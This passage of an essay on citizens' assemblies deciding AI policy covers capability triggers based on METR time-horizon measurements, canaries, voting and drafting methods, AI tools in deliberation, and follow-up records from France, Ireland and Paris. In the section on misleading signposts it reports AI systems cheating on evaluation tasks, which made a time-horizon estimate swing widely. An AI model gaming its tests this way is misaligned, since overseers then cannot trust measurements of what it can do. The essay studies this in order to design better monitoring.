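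A sixth line is worth adding to say whether the trigger counts as reached when a reading is missing, either because a company refuses the test or because the inspectorate can't get a reliable result. Otherwise, a company near the limit has an incentive to be difficult to test. Members might decide that a missing reading counts as reaching the trigger after 60 days, unless the inspectorate explains publicly why it shouldn't.

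In 2023, a reader asked the Odyssean Institute how slow deliberation could help with crises that need quick decisions. The institute replied that badly prepared and well prepared administrations can both act quickly, but differ in what they have ready. This is a good argument for conditional recommendations, because the assembly can take its time before the event and the minister has its recommendations to work from when an indicator reaches the trigger.

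### How early the trigger has to be

The trigger has to come well before the danger, because the action takes time. Suppose experts tell the members that a system scoring 64 hours on the practice attacks could shut down a country's hospitals, and the best system today scores 2. If the score keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(time the action takes ÷ doubling time)

If the score doubles every four months and the action takes 12 months, the score doubles three times before the action is complete, so the trigger must be 64 ÷ 2³ = 8. If the score doubles every three months, it doubles four times, and the trigger must be 64 ÷ 2⁴ = 4. A one-month error in the doubling time therefore changes the trigger by a factor of two.

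The trigger should also depend on the time between tests. If the inspectorate tests every four months, a system could score just under 8 in one test and nearly 16 in the next, which would leave only eight months to act. To be safe, members should add the four months to the 12, which lowers the trigger to 4. If tests were yearly, like the Signal Group's reports, the trigger would have to be 1, which today's best system has already passed.

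The best-known real measurements of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task, in the time a person would need, that a system completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. Applied to the example, they give very different triggers:

| Period | Doubling time | Trigger, if the danger level is 64 and the action takes a year |
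|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 18 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 4 |

If a government set the trigger at 18 based on the long-run trend, and growth then matched the most recent rate, the government would have a little over five months for a job that takes a year. The growth rate is also uncertain. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which would put the trigger anywhere from about 6 to 13.

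The doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling times while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. They changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a system's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one and horizons double every four months, the warning comes nearly five months late. The error matters less if experts set the danger level on the same scale, because both numbers are then wrong in the same direction.

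Progress can also be uneven while the doubling time stays steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading systems passed through the easier range after 2023, so some of the fast growth in that period may not continue.

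Growth could also speed up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That estimate comes mainly from a different index, so it doesn't justify simply halving the doubling times above. If the doubling time in the example did fall from four months to two, the trigger would have to be 1 even with continuous testing.

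When the answer is that sensitive, the best remedy is often to make the action faster. If parliament passes the licensing law and the inspectorate hires its staff in advance, licensing might take effect in six months instead of 12. With a doubling time of four months, the trigger rises from 8 to about 23. A higher trigger makes the country less likely to introduce licensing for systems that never become dangerous.

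Members can also attach different actions to different triggers. At a reading of 4, the inspectorate might only have to test monthly and the minister might only have to publish draft rules. Both steps are cheap and easy to reverse, so a false alarm does little harm. Licensing would wait for a higher reading, provided this preparation has made it quick enough to introduce.

### Canaries

Task length tracks one ability as it grows. Another kind of warning is a new ability that makes several others possible. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, describe a way to look for these, named after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air:

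1. Choose an event that matters, and ask experts what stands in its way. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of today's methods, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines still lack. Each limit, once overcome, is a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a map, with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it would help to bring about.
3. Pick out the milestones with many arrows leading from them, or those that block the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

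Their first illustration is the use of AI to manipulate voters. People who run online campaigns might report that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map what a more convincing bot would need, and might choose progress in recognising emotion in text as a canary.

The second illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about what current methods lacked. From the resulting map, Cremer and Whittlestone suggested three canaries. The first was flexible memory, which they thought would let a system keep learning. The others were a way to represent the parts of a problem separately so they can be recombined, and the ability to reason about things the system can't observe directly, such as someone's intentions.

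Cremer and Whittlestone drew that map themselves to show what their method, which they call a prototype, could produce. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, even though Demis Hassabis says memory is still unsolved. An office that watched only for flexible memory would have had no warning of these results. A canary can be useful when it appears, but its absence is weak evidence that nothing important is happening.

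The method also works only if the canary appears some time before the event, and Cremer and Whittlestone accept that there may be very little time between them. They would rather monitor too many canaries than miss one, which makes less sense when the response is a law that closes businesses than when it is more monitoring. They also warn that a good map of the capabilities AI still lacks could help researchers build them.

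The method doesn't determine which events to worry about, and Cremer and Whittlestone propose that affected citizens could help choose them. Assembly members could pick the three events they most want warning of, and experts could map the steps that could lead to each. Before a canary goes into a recommendation, somebody has to turn it into a test with a numerical threshold. "Flexible memory" is too vague to be a trigger, because two experts could look at the same system and disagree about whether it has any.

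### Signposts that mislead

A system may cheat on the test. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it scored cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. With a trigger of 16 hours, whether the minister had to act would have depended on the scoring rule.

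The recommendation should therefore specify how to score cheating, and the right rule depends on the danger being monitored. Cheating should count as failure when the signpost measures useful office work. But if the signpost measures hacking, a system that breaks into the marking software has shown some of the ability the inspectors are looking for, so the break-in should not count as failure.

Tests can also have too few hard tasks to measure the most capable systems precisely. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,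 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Members should decide in advance whether the best estimate must pass a trigger for it to count as reached, or whether it is enough for the top of the range to pass it. For precautions that are easy to take, using the top of the range seems reasonable.

Changing the test can move a system across a trigger even if the system stays the same. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour trigger on the new test but not on the old one. Inspectors will have to update their tests, but they should run the old and new versions together for a while and publish both results.

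A test may also measure something different from what members care about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's test, a system released in February could complete half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The systems and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but AI would have reached an eight-hour trigger on METR's measure and probably not on OpenAI's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work.

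That criticism is strong for a signpost about jobs but weaker for one about cyberattacks, because an attacker can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once. An assembly could use both kinds of measure for jobs. Preparations would start when either measure reached its trigger, and costly action would start only when both had.

The public can't see some signposts, such as the acceleration at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) points out that the case for it was disputable using released models alone, and became clear only with data on unreleased ones. METR saw those data because Anthropic invited it in. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR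 would like.

OpenAI says companies should have to track and report signs that AI is speeding up AI research. An assembly could recommend a version with fewer gaps, in which the inspectorate would have a legal right to test unreleased systems. The inspectorate could keep technical details secret, but would have to publish the reading and whether it had passed the trigger.

Even people with access can miss when a threshold is reached. Anthropic had set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. After METR investigated, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, said it looked as if they already had. METR's estimate is for October, so Anthropic may have been right in August. The estimate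 is a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, so the company may still not have reached the threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report replaced simple definitions of the company's thresholds with more detailed ones. The added detail may well be an improvement, but a company that writes the threshold, does the measuring and decides whether it has passed has too much control over the result. In the example, parliament would set the trigger and the inspectorate would do the measuring, and neither could do the other's job.

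### Models the members can't check

So far, the members have needed only a few tables and some arithmetic, but a full robust decision making study may run thousands of futures through a computer model that hardly anyone in the room can read. In 2023, a reader of the Odyssean Institute's proposal objected that members can't check its methods, and that objection matters most for a study like this. The reader compared the proposal with the *Planungszelle*, a German form of citizens' jury in which everybody involved can follow the process and check one another's work, which is part of why people accept the result.

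The institute agreed that modelling carried this risk, but said that members would learn about the models' limits and ranges of uncertainty and that the assembly would have the final say. It added that specialists are well aware of the danger of mistaking a model for the world, and that some questions don't need a model.

The last point is the most convincing. Giving members the final decision does little to protect them if they can't tell that a model's inputs favour one policy, and a lesson on the limits of models could leave them equally suspicious of good and bad ones. A table is probably enough for choosing between three licensing policies. A model is worth using when policies interact in ways that people can't work out in their heads, as with a tax that changes which companies invest and therefore how fast AI develops.

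When an assembly does need a model, it should have at least two, from teams that don't work together. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) recommends repairing trust in expert advice by using several models and having experts and the public work out solutions together. Suppose inspection powers rank first in one team's model and licensing ranks first in the other's. The teams then need to find the assumption that explains the difference. They might discover that in one model, companies move abroad within a year of a licensing law, while in the other they stay. Members can then call a witness who has watched companies respond to similar laws.

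The reader also suggested that members approve the list of policies, the outcomes that count and the choice of teams before anyone sees a result, which makes it harder to choose a model because of the answer it gives. Members could then ask each team what would have to be true for its preferred policy to come last. A team that can't answer in a sentence or two either doesn't understand its model or hasn't tested it enough.

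An assembly can test a team's model against an old decision instead of asking for a prediction. In 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the organisation's combat modellers to predict the Falklands war while the British fleet was still sailing south. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations existed to provide insight, which the sceptics took as an excuse. A fairer test would have been whether the simulations could help the British decide which ships to bring. An assembly could set a similar test by giving each team only what people knew about radiology in 2016, then checking whether its futures include one in which AI reads scans well and hospitals still need more radiologists. If none of them does, members have a good reason to rely less on that team's futures for AI.

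## Running the discussions and the vote

After members test their proposals, they agree on the wording and vote. They do most of this work at tables of about eight, where a facilitator can easily influence the result without meaning to.

### Tables, drafts and amendments

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises the rules for moderators of Stanford University's deliberative polls. Moderators don't give opinions, add outside information, take a show of hands or correct false statements. They encourage everyone to speak, and to talk to each other rather than to the moderator.

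Facilitators are barred from correcting facts because one who settles disputes soon becomes the table's expert. But AI changes quickly, and a table could spend an hour discussing a claim that is no longer true. The facilitator can write the disputed claim on a card and pass it to the content group, which answers in the next plenary session so that every table hears the same answer. Plenary sessions are also for hearing witnesses and reports from the tables. Each table should agree on its questions beforehand, or the people most comfortable with a microphone will ask most of them.

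A deliberative poll ends with a questionnaire, but an assembly has to produce a text. One workable routine is:

1. Each table drafts a proposal on a single page, with its reasons.
2. The page moves to another table, which notes what it would change and whether anyone there couldn't accept the proposal at all. After three moves, about 30 members have worked on it.
3. The page returns to the first table, which accepts or rejects each comment and says why.
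4. One member from each table joins a drafting group that merges overlapping proposals. Staff can fix the grammar and ask a lawyer whether the words do what members intend, but members approve every change.
5. Any ten members can propose an amendment in the plenary. The assembly votes on the amendments, then on the whole text.

Choosing a number requires a different method. The assembly can take the median, or middle answer, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. Suppose five members want licensing to begin when AI can complete cyberattacks that take people a certain number of hours, and they propose 4, 4, 8, 16 and 64. The average is about 19 hours and the median is 8. If the last member had proposed 1,000 instead of 64, the average would jump to about 206 but the median would still be 8.

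The order of the votes can also decide the result. Suppose 100 members are choosing between no licensing, licensing and a ban. For 35 of them, that is also their order of preference. Another 33 prefer licensing, then a ban, then no licensing. The other 32 want a ban, but would rather have no licensing than a scheme that makes dangerous systems look safe. No licensing then beats licensing by 67 to 33, licensing beats a ban by 68 to 32, and a ban beats no licensing by 65 to 35. If the assembly votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Organisers should therefore fix the order before anyone knows how members are leaning, or have members rank all the options at once, which would at least reveal when no option beats both of the others.

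### Whether discussion changes minds

In September 2019, 523 American voters spent three days discussing 47 policy proposals, while a control group of 844 only answered the questionnaires. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that 26 of the proposals had sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. On 20 of those, the two parties' average views moved closer, sometimes because one party shifted by as much as 40 percentage points. The control group's views hardly changed.

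By late 2020 most participants had drifted back towards their earlier positions. An assembly's report therefore records what members concluded after hearing the evidence, but it is a poor guide to what they will think a year later. This is another reason to write down their reasoning at the time.

The control group shows that the event caused the changes, but not that the event was balanced. Average views moved to the left on four of the five subjects. A year later, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with about four points in the control group. CDDRL describes an awakening of civic capacities, but a sceptic could reasonably ask to check whether the briefing papers were balanced.

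The opposite worry is that discussion makes people more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that groups tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) tested this on 63 people in Colorado. Groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met separately to discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme, according to *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), so a secret ballot alone won't prevent the shift.

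Mixed groups behave differently. Across 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups, the group moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of the 2,601 cases in which a group discussed an issue. Members' views became more alike in about 60% of cases, though usually only slightly. Groups also did not drift towards the views of their richer or better-educated members.

Those groups had balanced papers and a random mix of people, and an assembly can copy both. But they were not asked to agree on anything, whereas assembly members have to produce a joint text, which puts more pressure on anyone who disagrees. The polls are therefore only partly reassuring. Private questionnaires before and after each weekend would show whether members are converging faster than the evidence justifies.

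Random seating can also leave a table without a minority view. If 25 of 100 members oppose building AI more capable than people, a randomly filled table of eight has about a 9% chance of including none of them. With 12 tables, at least one will probably have no opponents. Organisers can prevent this by using answers to the attitude question from recruitment to mix views at each table, without telling the facilitators, and by changing the tables every weekend.

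### Technologies that don't exist yet

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, warn that most adults are out of practice at imagining the future, so they can easily end up projecting the present forward when they discuss it. Discussions of genome editing and solar geoengineering offer some evidence of how people cope with this difficulty.

In 2022, a British citizens' jury discussed whether the government should, in any circumstances, consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. All 21 members had experience of genetic conditions, their own or a relative's, so they had a personal stake in the question and couldn't represent the whole public. Most said yes, with conditions on matters such as safety and regulation. The question suited an uncertain technology because members could say what they required before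 the law changed without predicting when anyone would achieve it.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed high in the atmosphere. About ten years earlier, a British project called SPICE planned to test the equipment by pumping water up a one-kilometre hose to a balloon. In workshops with members of the public, almost everyone was willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with anyone using the particles. The participants dealt with the uncertainty by treating allowing research and allowing deployment as separate decisions. The workshops were small and weren't a citizens' assembly. The project later cancelled the test.

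This separation is harder to make with AI. Spraying water from a hose can't accidentally cool the planet, but a company that trains a system to find out what it can do already has that system. Members could still allow training and testing under safeguards while forbidding release, provided they ask how well the safeguards work.

In April 2021, 308 people in the United States used Stanford's online platform to discuss gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. This larger exercise might have taught organisers more, but Gelauff and colleagues searched for a published account and found none.

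The people in Britain showed they could attach sensible conditions to an unfamiliar technology. But they had an easier job than an assembly on advanced AI, because the experts could at least tell them what the technology was meant to do.

### A ballot that shows why members disagree

Suppose an assembly votes by 52 to 48 to license AI systems that could attack hospitals. A minister would conclude that members are split over licensing. They might actually be split over whether such systems are coming, or over whether inspectors would recognise one. A better ballot asks about these separately:

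> 1. If an AI system could shut down a hospital network without human help, would you support licensing such systems?
> 2. How likely is such a system to exist by the end of 2030? (Below 10%, 10–50%, above 50%, or "I can't say")
> 3. Would you support licensing now, without waiting to find out?
> 4. If you answered no to question 1, is your main reason that licensing wouldn't work, would cost too much or is wrong in principle?

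Here are invented results from 100 members for that measure, and for a ban on AI companions for under-16s if most of them came to talk to one every day:

| | Licensing | Ban on AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Would support it if this happened | 91 | 51 |
| Think the chance is below 10% | 30 | 4 |
| Think it is 10–50% | 22 | 11 |
| Think it is above 50% | 34 | 78 |
| Can't say | 14 | 7 |
| Would support it now | 52 | 47 |

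In a single vote, both measures would have looked evenly split. On licensing, however, members agree about what to do but disagree about what will happen. The organisers can check this by keeping each member's answers together on one unsigned sheet. They might find that 31 of the 34 members who think such a system is likely want licensing now, compared with four of the 30 who think it very unlikely. The assembly should make a conditional recommendation, which 91 members could support.

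Most members expect the same future for AI companions but still disagree about whether to ban them. Suppose 38 of the 49 opponents say a ban is wrong in principle and 11 say it wouldn't work. A trial might persuade the 11, but no forecast will settle the question for the other 38, so the report should describe the disagreement as one about values.

This kind of ballot has weaknesses. A conditional yes is easy to give, because members may feel they are agreeing to something that will never happen. The question should therefore state what the policy would delay or give up, such as six months' delay to useful systems. Members may also pick the likelihood that suits the policy they already prefer, and Lempert and colleagues warned that opposing sides do this. Comparing members' answers with estimates they wrote privately after the briefing would reveal some of these cases. The answers to question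 2 explain the vote but should not be reported as a forecast, because the experts' ranges remain the better guide to what will happen.

### Thresholds and minority statements

In an assembly of 100, 51 votes are enough to pass a proposal, but the margin of error is about ten points, so it takes about 60 votes to be reasonably sure that most of the public would agree after the same process. With 67 votes, support in the population would probably be between 58% and 76%.

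A higher threshold gives a minister more confidence but favours the current law. Under an 80% rule, 21 members could block any proposal, and where no law on AI exists, a blocked proposal leaves the decision with the companies. Requiring unanimity is worse because it gives the last objector a veto and puts them under great pressure. It also encourages the drafters to remove anything definite.

Two-thirds seems a sensible threshold for calling a proposal a recommendation. The assembly should set the threshold before drafting begins and publish the vote count for every proposal, including those that failed. It could list a proposal with 60 votes as a majority view rather than a recommendation.

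Members who lose a vote should be able to explain why. Any five could have the right to a minority statement of up to half a page, printed directly below the recommendation. They should write it themselves, because the winning side or the staff would probably make it sound milder. For example:

> Six of us voted against licensing. We agree that these systems would be dangerous, but we think inspectors would miss them and hospitals would relax their own defences. We would change our minds if inspectors caught nine out of ten hidden test cases.

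A minister can see from this that the objection is about facts, and can see what evidence would answer it. If the inspectors do later miss a dangerous system, the government will also already have an account of what some members thought would go wrong.

### AI tools at the tables

The best-known experiment with AI in deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It works like this:

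1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with those rankings.
4. The group sees the leading drafts, chooses one and criticises it. The system then produces revised versions, and the group votes again.

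A round took about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and were less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion, while the revised ones gave minority views more than their proportional weight. It attributes most of the machine's advantage to the simulated election.

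Those are good results for the task, but an assembly has to do more than find wording that people will endorse. The participants never spoke to each other, so Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that the process counts as deliberation at all. A system that selects for agreement could also undermine the two-part ballot. Members who disagree about whether AI will escape human control might all endorse "strong safeguards", and the record would no longer show their disagreement. The machine would be more useful for suggesting compromise wording after members have written down where they differ.

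Summaries carry a related risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise people's written opinions on ten questions, with 300 opinions per question. To study minority views, it used 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. The summaries represented people who thought their view was unusual less well than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question on tariffs and about 0.02 for one on how AI changes people's lives. These gaps are small, and the scores came from another model that agreed only moderately with human judges. But the gaps were all in the same direction, and groups picked at random showed almost no gap. Newer models may do better, but an organiser should test that on old transcripts first.

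Where a comment falls in a transcript can also matter. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) finds that models use different parts of a long debate unevenly, and that summarising in stages reduces the problem. An assembly could summarise each table's discussion separately, let the table correct its summary, and then combine the summaries. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes a tool that turns a transcript into a map of arguments. A map may suit an assembly better than a summary because it doesn't have to present a single conclusion.

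Translation is probably the most useful application of AI in an assembly. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages. At the end of each day, members received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had checked. Chwalisz and colleagues present this as a success, although one of them runs the company that made the tool. They also quote a facilitator who called grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and report that the room loses energy when AI takes over that work. This is a good reason to let members do the grouping even if a model is faster.

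Replacing facilitators with software is harder to judge. Stanford's platform manages the queue of speakers, limits long speeches and privately prompts quiet people to speak. Gelauff and colleagues, who built it, describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. This result is encouraging for online deliberative polls, but the participants didn't have to draft anything together.

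The think tank Demos had a more mixed experience in the London borough of Camden, where 41 residents discussed social care online. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that between 83% and 93% felt able to share their views in the sessions where groups mostly ran themselves. Yet some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant saw two others hardly speak. An assembly on advanced AI must discuss harder material and write a text, so it should keep a human facilitator at each table. Software can take the notes and privately tell the facilitator who hasn't spoken.

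AI can also help people phrase what they want to say. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which suggested rewordings improved mutual understanding between political opponents without changing their views on policy. Chwalisz and colleagues object that softening harsh language can deprive people of practice in handling conflict. In an assembly, speakers should decide whether to use a suggested rewording, and listeners should know when AI has softened what they receive.

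### When the tools come from the companies under discussion

Most of these tools run on models from a few large AI companies. If an assembly is deciding whether to license those companies, their own models could end up summarising the case against them. A model could summarise that case unfairly even if its developer never told it to. It could describe regulation as a "burden" and delay as a "cost" because much of its training text does, and tired participants might adopt those words.

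Using models from two rival companies would catch a bias in favour of either company, but not a bias they share, such as a preference for light regulation. An open model that the organisers run themselves gives them more control, though it may well come from an AI company too. Chwalisz and colleagues favour models from public institutions, such as Spain's ALIA, but accept that the results might be worse at first.

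Organisers can test the model that writes the summaries for some kinds of bias before the first weekend. They could take 20 statements criticising one AI company, swap in the name of another, and see whether the summaries become milder or harsher. They could also compare how it summarises a proposal to license AI systems and an equally strict one to license medicines. A model that passes may still be biased in ways that nobody tested, so organisers should publish the prompts and the raw summaries.

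Processing the tables' conversations on a company's servers also creates a confidentiality problem. The company could in principle learn which proposals are gaining support weeks before the vote, and use that knowledge to lobby. A contract can forbid this, but members would have no way to check that the company complied. Recordings of draft discussions should therefore stay on machines that the organisers control.

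A sensible rule for an assembly on advanced AI is to use models for transcription and translation, with people checking both, but not to write or edit the recommendations. Drafting without models might take an extra day, but otherwise any company that disliked the report could point out that a competitor's chatbot had helped write it.

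## Getting recommendations acted on

After the last vote, the assembly hands its report to the commissioning body and usually dissolves. Officials sort the recommendations by department, and each department drafts a reply. Chwalisz writes in *From Recommendations to Implementation* that officials usually take months to respond, and by then they may have diluted, misread or forgotten the recommendations. The facts about AI can also change before officials reply.

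### A promise the commissioning body can keep

The best time to prevent this is before the first meeting, when the commissioning body doesn't yet know which recommendations it will dislike. It can commit itself to five things:

1. It will answer every recommendation, with reasons for anything it rejects.
2. It will do so by a fixed date.
3. Officials will help members turn their proposals into workable text.
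4. Each accepted recommendation will have a named owner, meaning one official or minister who has to get it done.
5. It will publish progress at set intervals, and members can question the owners in public.

A minister's promise might read:

> I will answer each recommendation within four months, and parliament will debate my answers within six. I will then publish a progress report every six months for two years and present it to the members.

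This promises an answer, not agreement, so the minister can keep it whatever the members recommend. The French president promised much more.

### France's climate convention and its many counts

In 2019, after mass protests against a carbon tax, Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members had to find fair ways to cut France's emissions by 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum (Morrow, 2021, *French citizens' climate team judges government in final session*). The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. According to Natura Sciences, Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 unfiltered.

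Counts of how many proposals France enacted vary widely. In February 2021, according to Modern Ghana, the government said that it had implemented 75 and was working on another 71. Those 146 were all the proposals Macron hadn't rejected. European Alternatives, a campaign group, counted only 15 that had been effectively implemented by the middle of that year. Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* found 46 in the climate bill, 17 of them only in part. The most careful count, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), found that France had implemented 20% of the 149 recommendations (about 30) and another 51% (about 76) in a modified form.

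The spread comes partly from the dates and partly from where people looked, since some proposals went into the budget or decrees instead of the bill. But most of the argument is about what "implemented" means. Members had asked the government to encourage compostable packaging made from plant materials. The government pointed to €80 million for recycling, meant to help local authorities deal with food and garden waste, and counted the proposal as at least partly done. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the government counted this way, although they were missing from the 2021 budget bill, where they belonged. Members also wanted to make "ecocide", the severe destruction of nature, a crime, and the government created a lesser offence, which could count as either a modified success or a refusal. The members rated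 the government's response 2.7 out of 10.

Any count also gives a duty to insulate every home the same weight as a small change in advertising rules. An assembly can prevent some of these disputes by writing, under each recommendation, what would have to exist for it to count as done. It should also say which recommendations depend on each other. European Alternatives reports that the French members saw their recommendations as a package, which a percentage doesn't reflect.

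The promise was a mistake, because a French president can't bind parliament. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it can't keep. But Carnegie Endowment (2020) credits the promise with giving the convention political weight, which brought in public law experts to make the proposals legally sound and drew national press attention. Members might have worked less hard on the details if the government had promised only to listen. When France opened its third national convention in 2025, the chair told members that they would not be writing the law.

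### Ireland, with and without a referendum

Ireland's reputation for citizens' assemblies rests mostly on the referendums that followed them. The country voted on same-sex marriage in 2015, after a convention in which a third of the members were politicians. An assembly of 2016–17 then considered the constitutional ban on abortion and, according to Slugger O'Toole's *What a genuine citizens’ assembly needs* (2026), "broke a profound social and political deadlock". In 2018 voters removed the ban by about two to one.

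Assemblies whose proposals didn't need a referendum have received slower responses. Ireland's assembly on drug use finished meeting in October 2023, submitted its report in December and saw it published on 25 January 2024, according to *Dáil Éireann debate. Questions 8–15* (2024) from the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. The Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2024) records that in May a parliamentary committee was still only "expected to shortly commence" examining the report. Departments were also still drafting their replies to two earlier assemblies, on biodiversity and on local government in Dublin. In *Citizens’ Assembly on Education*, Ó Cathasaigh, a member of the Dáil, the lower house, asked how to ensure that such reports were not "idly left on a shelf". The prime minister answered that many recommendations from the various assemblies had been put into effect.

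The assemblies on marriage and abortion succeeded partly because of the kind of change they proposed, not just the quality of their work. Only voters can change the Irish constitution, so once the government accepted those proposals, it had to hold a referendum. Carrying out a biodiversity report requires dozens of offices to change what they do about farms, rivers and planning, and no referendum forces a decision by a set date. Even a referendum doesn't guarantee success. After an assembly on gender equality recommended constitutional changes, the government wrote its own wording, and in March 2024 voters rejected both amendments by wide margins.

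Most countries can pass a law on AI without a referendum, so an assembly on AI, like the assembly on drugs, will usually not be followed by one. The nearest substitute is a vote in parliament on a date fixed in advance.

### How Paris turned 43 ideas into 20 measures

Paris has had a permanent assembly since October 2021. Its 100 members are chosen by lottery and replaced after about a year. They can put questions to the city council, submit formal requests, and draft resolutions for the council to vote on. In July 2024 the council adopted a resolution on homelessness that members had written.

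DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes the process through an interview with the assembly's secretary general, Elian Belon. A group of 40 members spent several months hearing more than 30 witnesses and visiting seven sites, and arrived at 43 recommendations. In three sessions, politicians and city officials then went through the list with them measure by measure, asking what was possible and how soon. Some of the discussions were tense. Members merged some ideas and dropped others, leaving 20 measures. All 100 members of the assembly discussed and amended the text, then approved it unanimously before it went to the council. The opposition parties had been invited to every plenary session, so the idea was not new to anyone on the council.

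"Law" slightly overstates the status of a city resolution, which can't change anything outside the city's powers. The most favourable accounts also come from people close to the project, such as Chwalisz, who helped to design the assembly. The city's own follow-up is more informative. When the council adopted the resolution, it also promised members a *droit de suite*, a right to know what happened next. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025) therefore marks each recommendation, a year later, as done, in progress or not done.

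The city has acted on some recommendations. Members wanted a committee in every district to follow each homeless person's situation, and all the districts have had one since September 2024. These committees drew up plans for more than 200 cases in their first few months. The city's response to other recommendations falls short of what members asked for. They wanted a study that would follow young people leaving care until they were 25, and the city was preparing a quick in-house study as a first step. They also asked for at least 3,000 new shelter places. The city's reply lists a series of sites, of which the two newest would take 80 people in families and about 50 young people. Emergency housing is the state's responsibility, so the city could only lobby for the rest.

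The assembly also asked for 100 "garden streets", with at least half their surface open to the soil. The city replied that it had put plants in more than 300 streets and squares since 2020, but it named only seven places that it now considered garden streets. Readers can see the gap because the city had to print its answer next to the request. It would be better still if someone other than the city assessed whether the request had been met.

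### What these records say about causes

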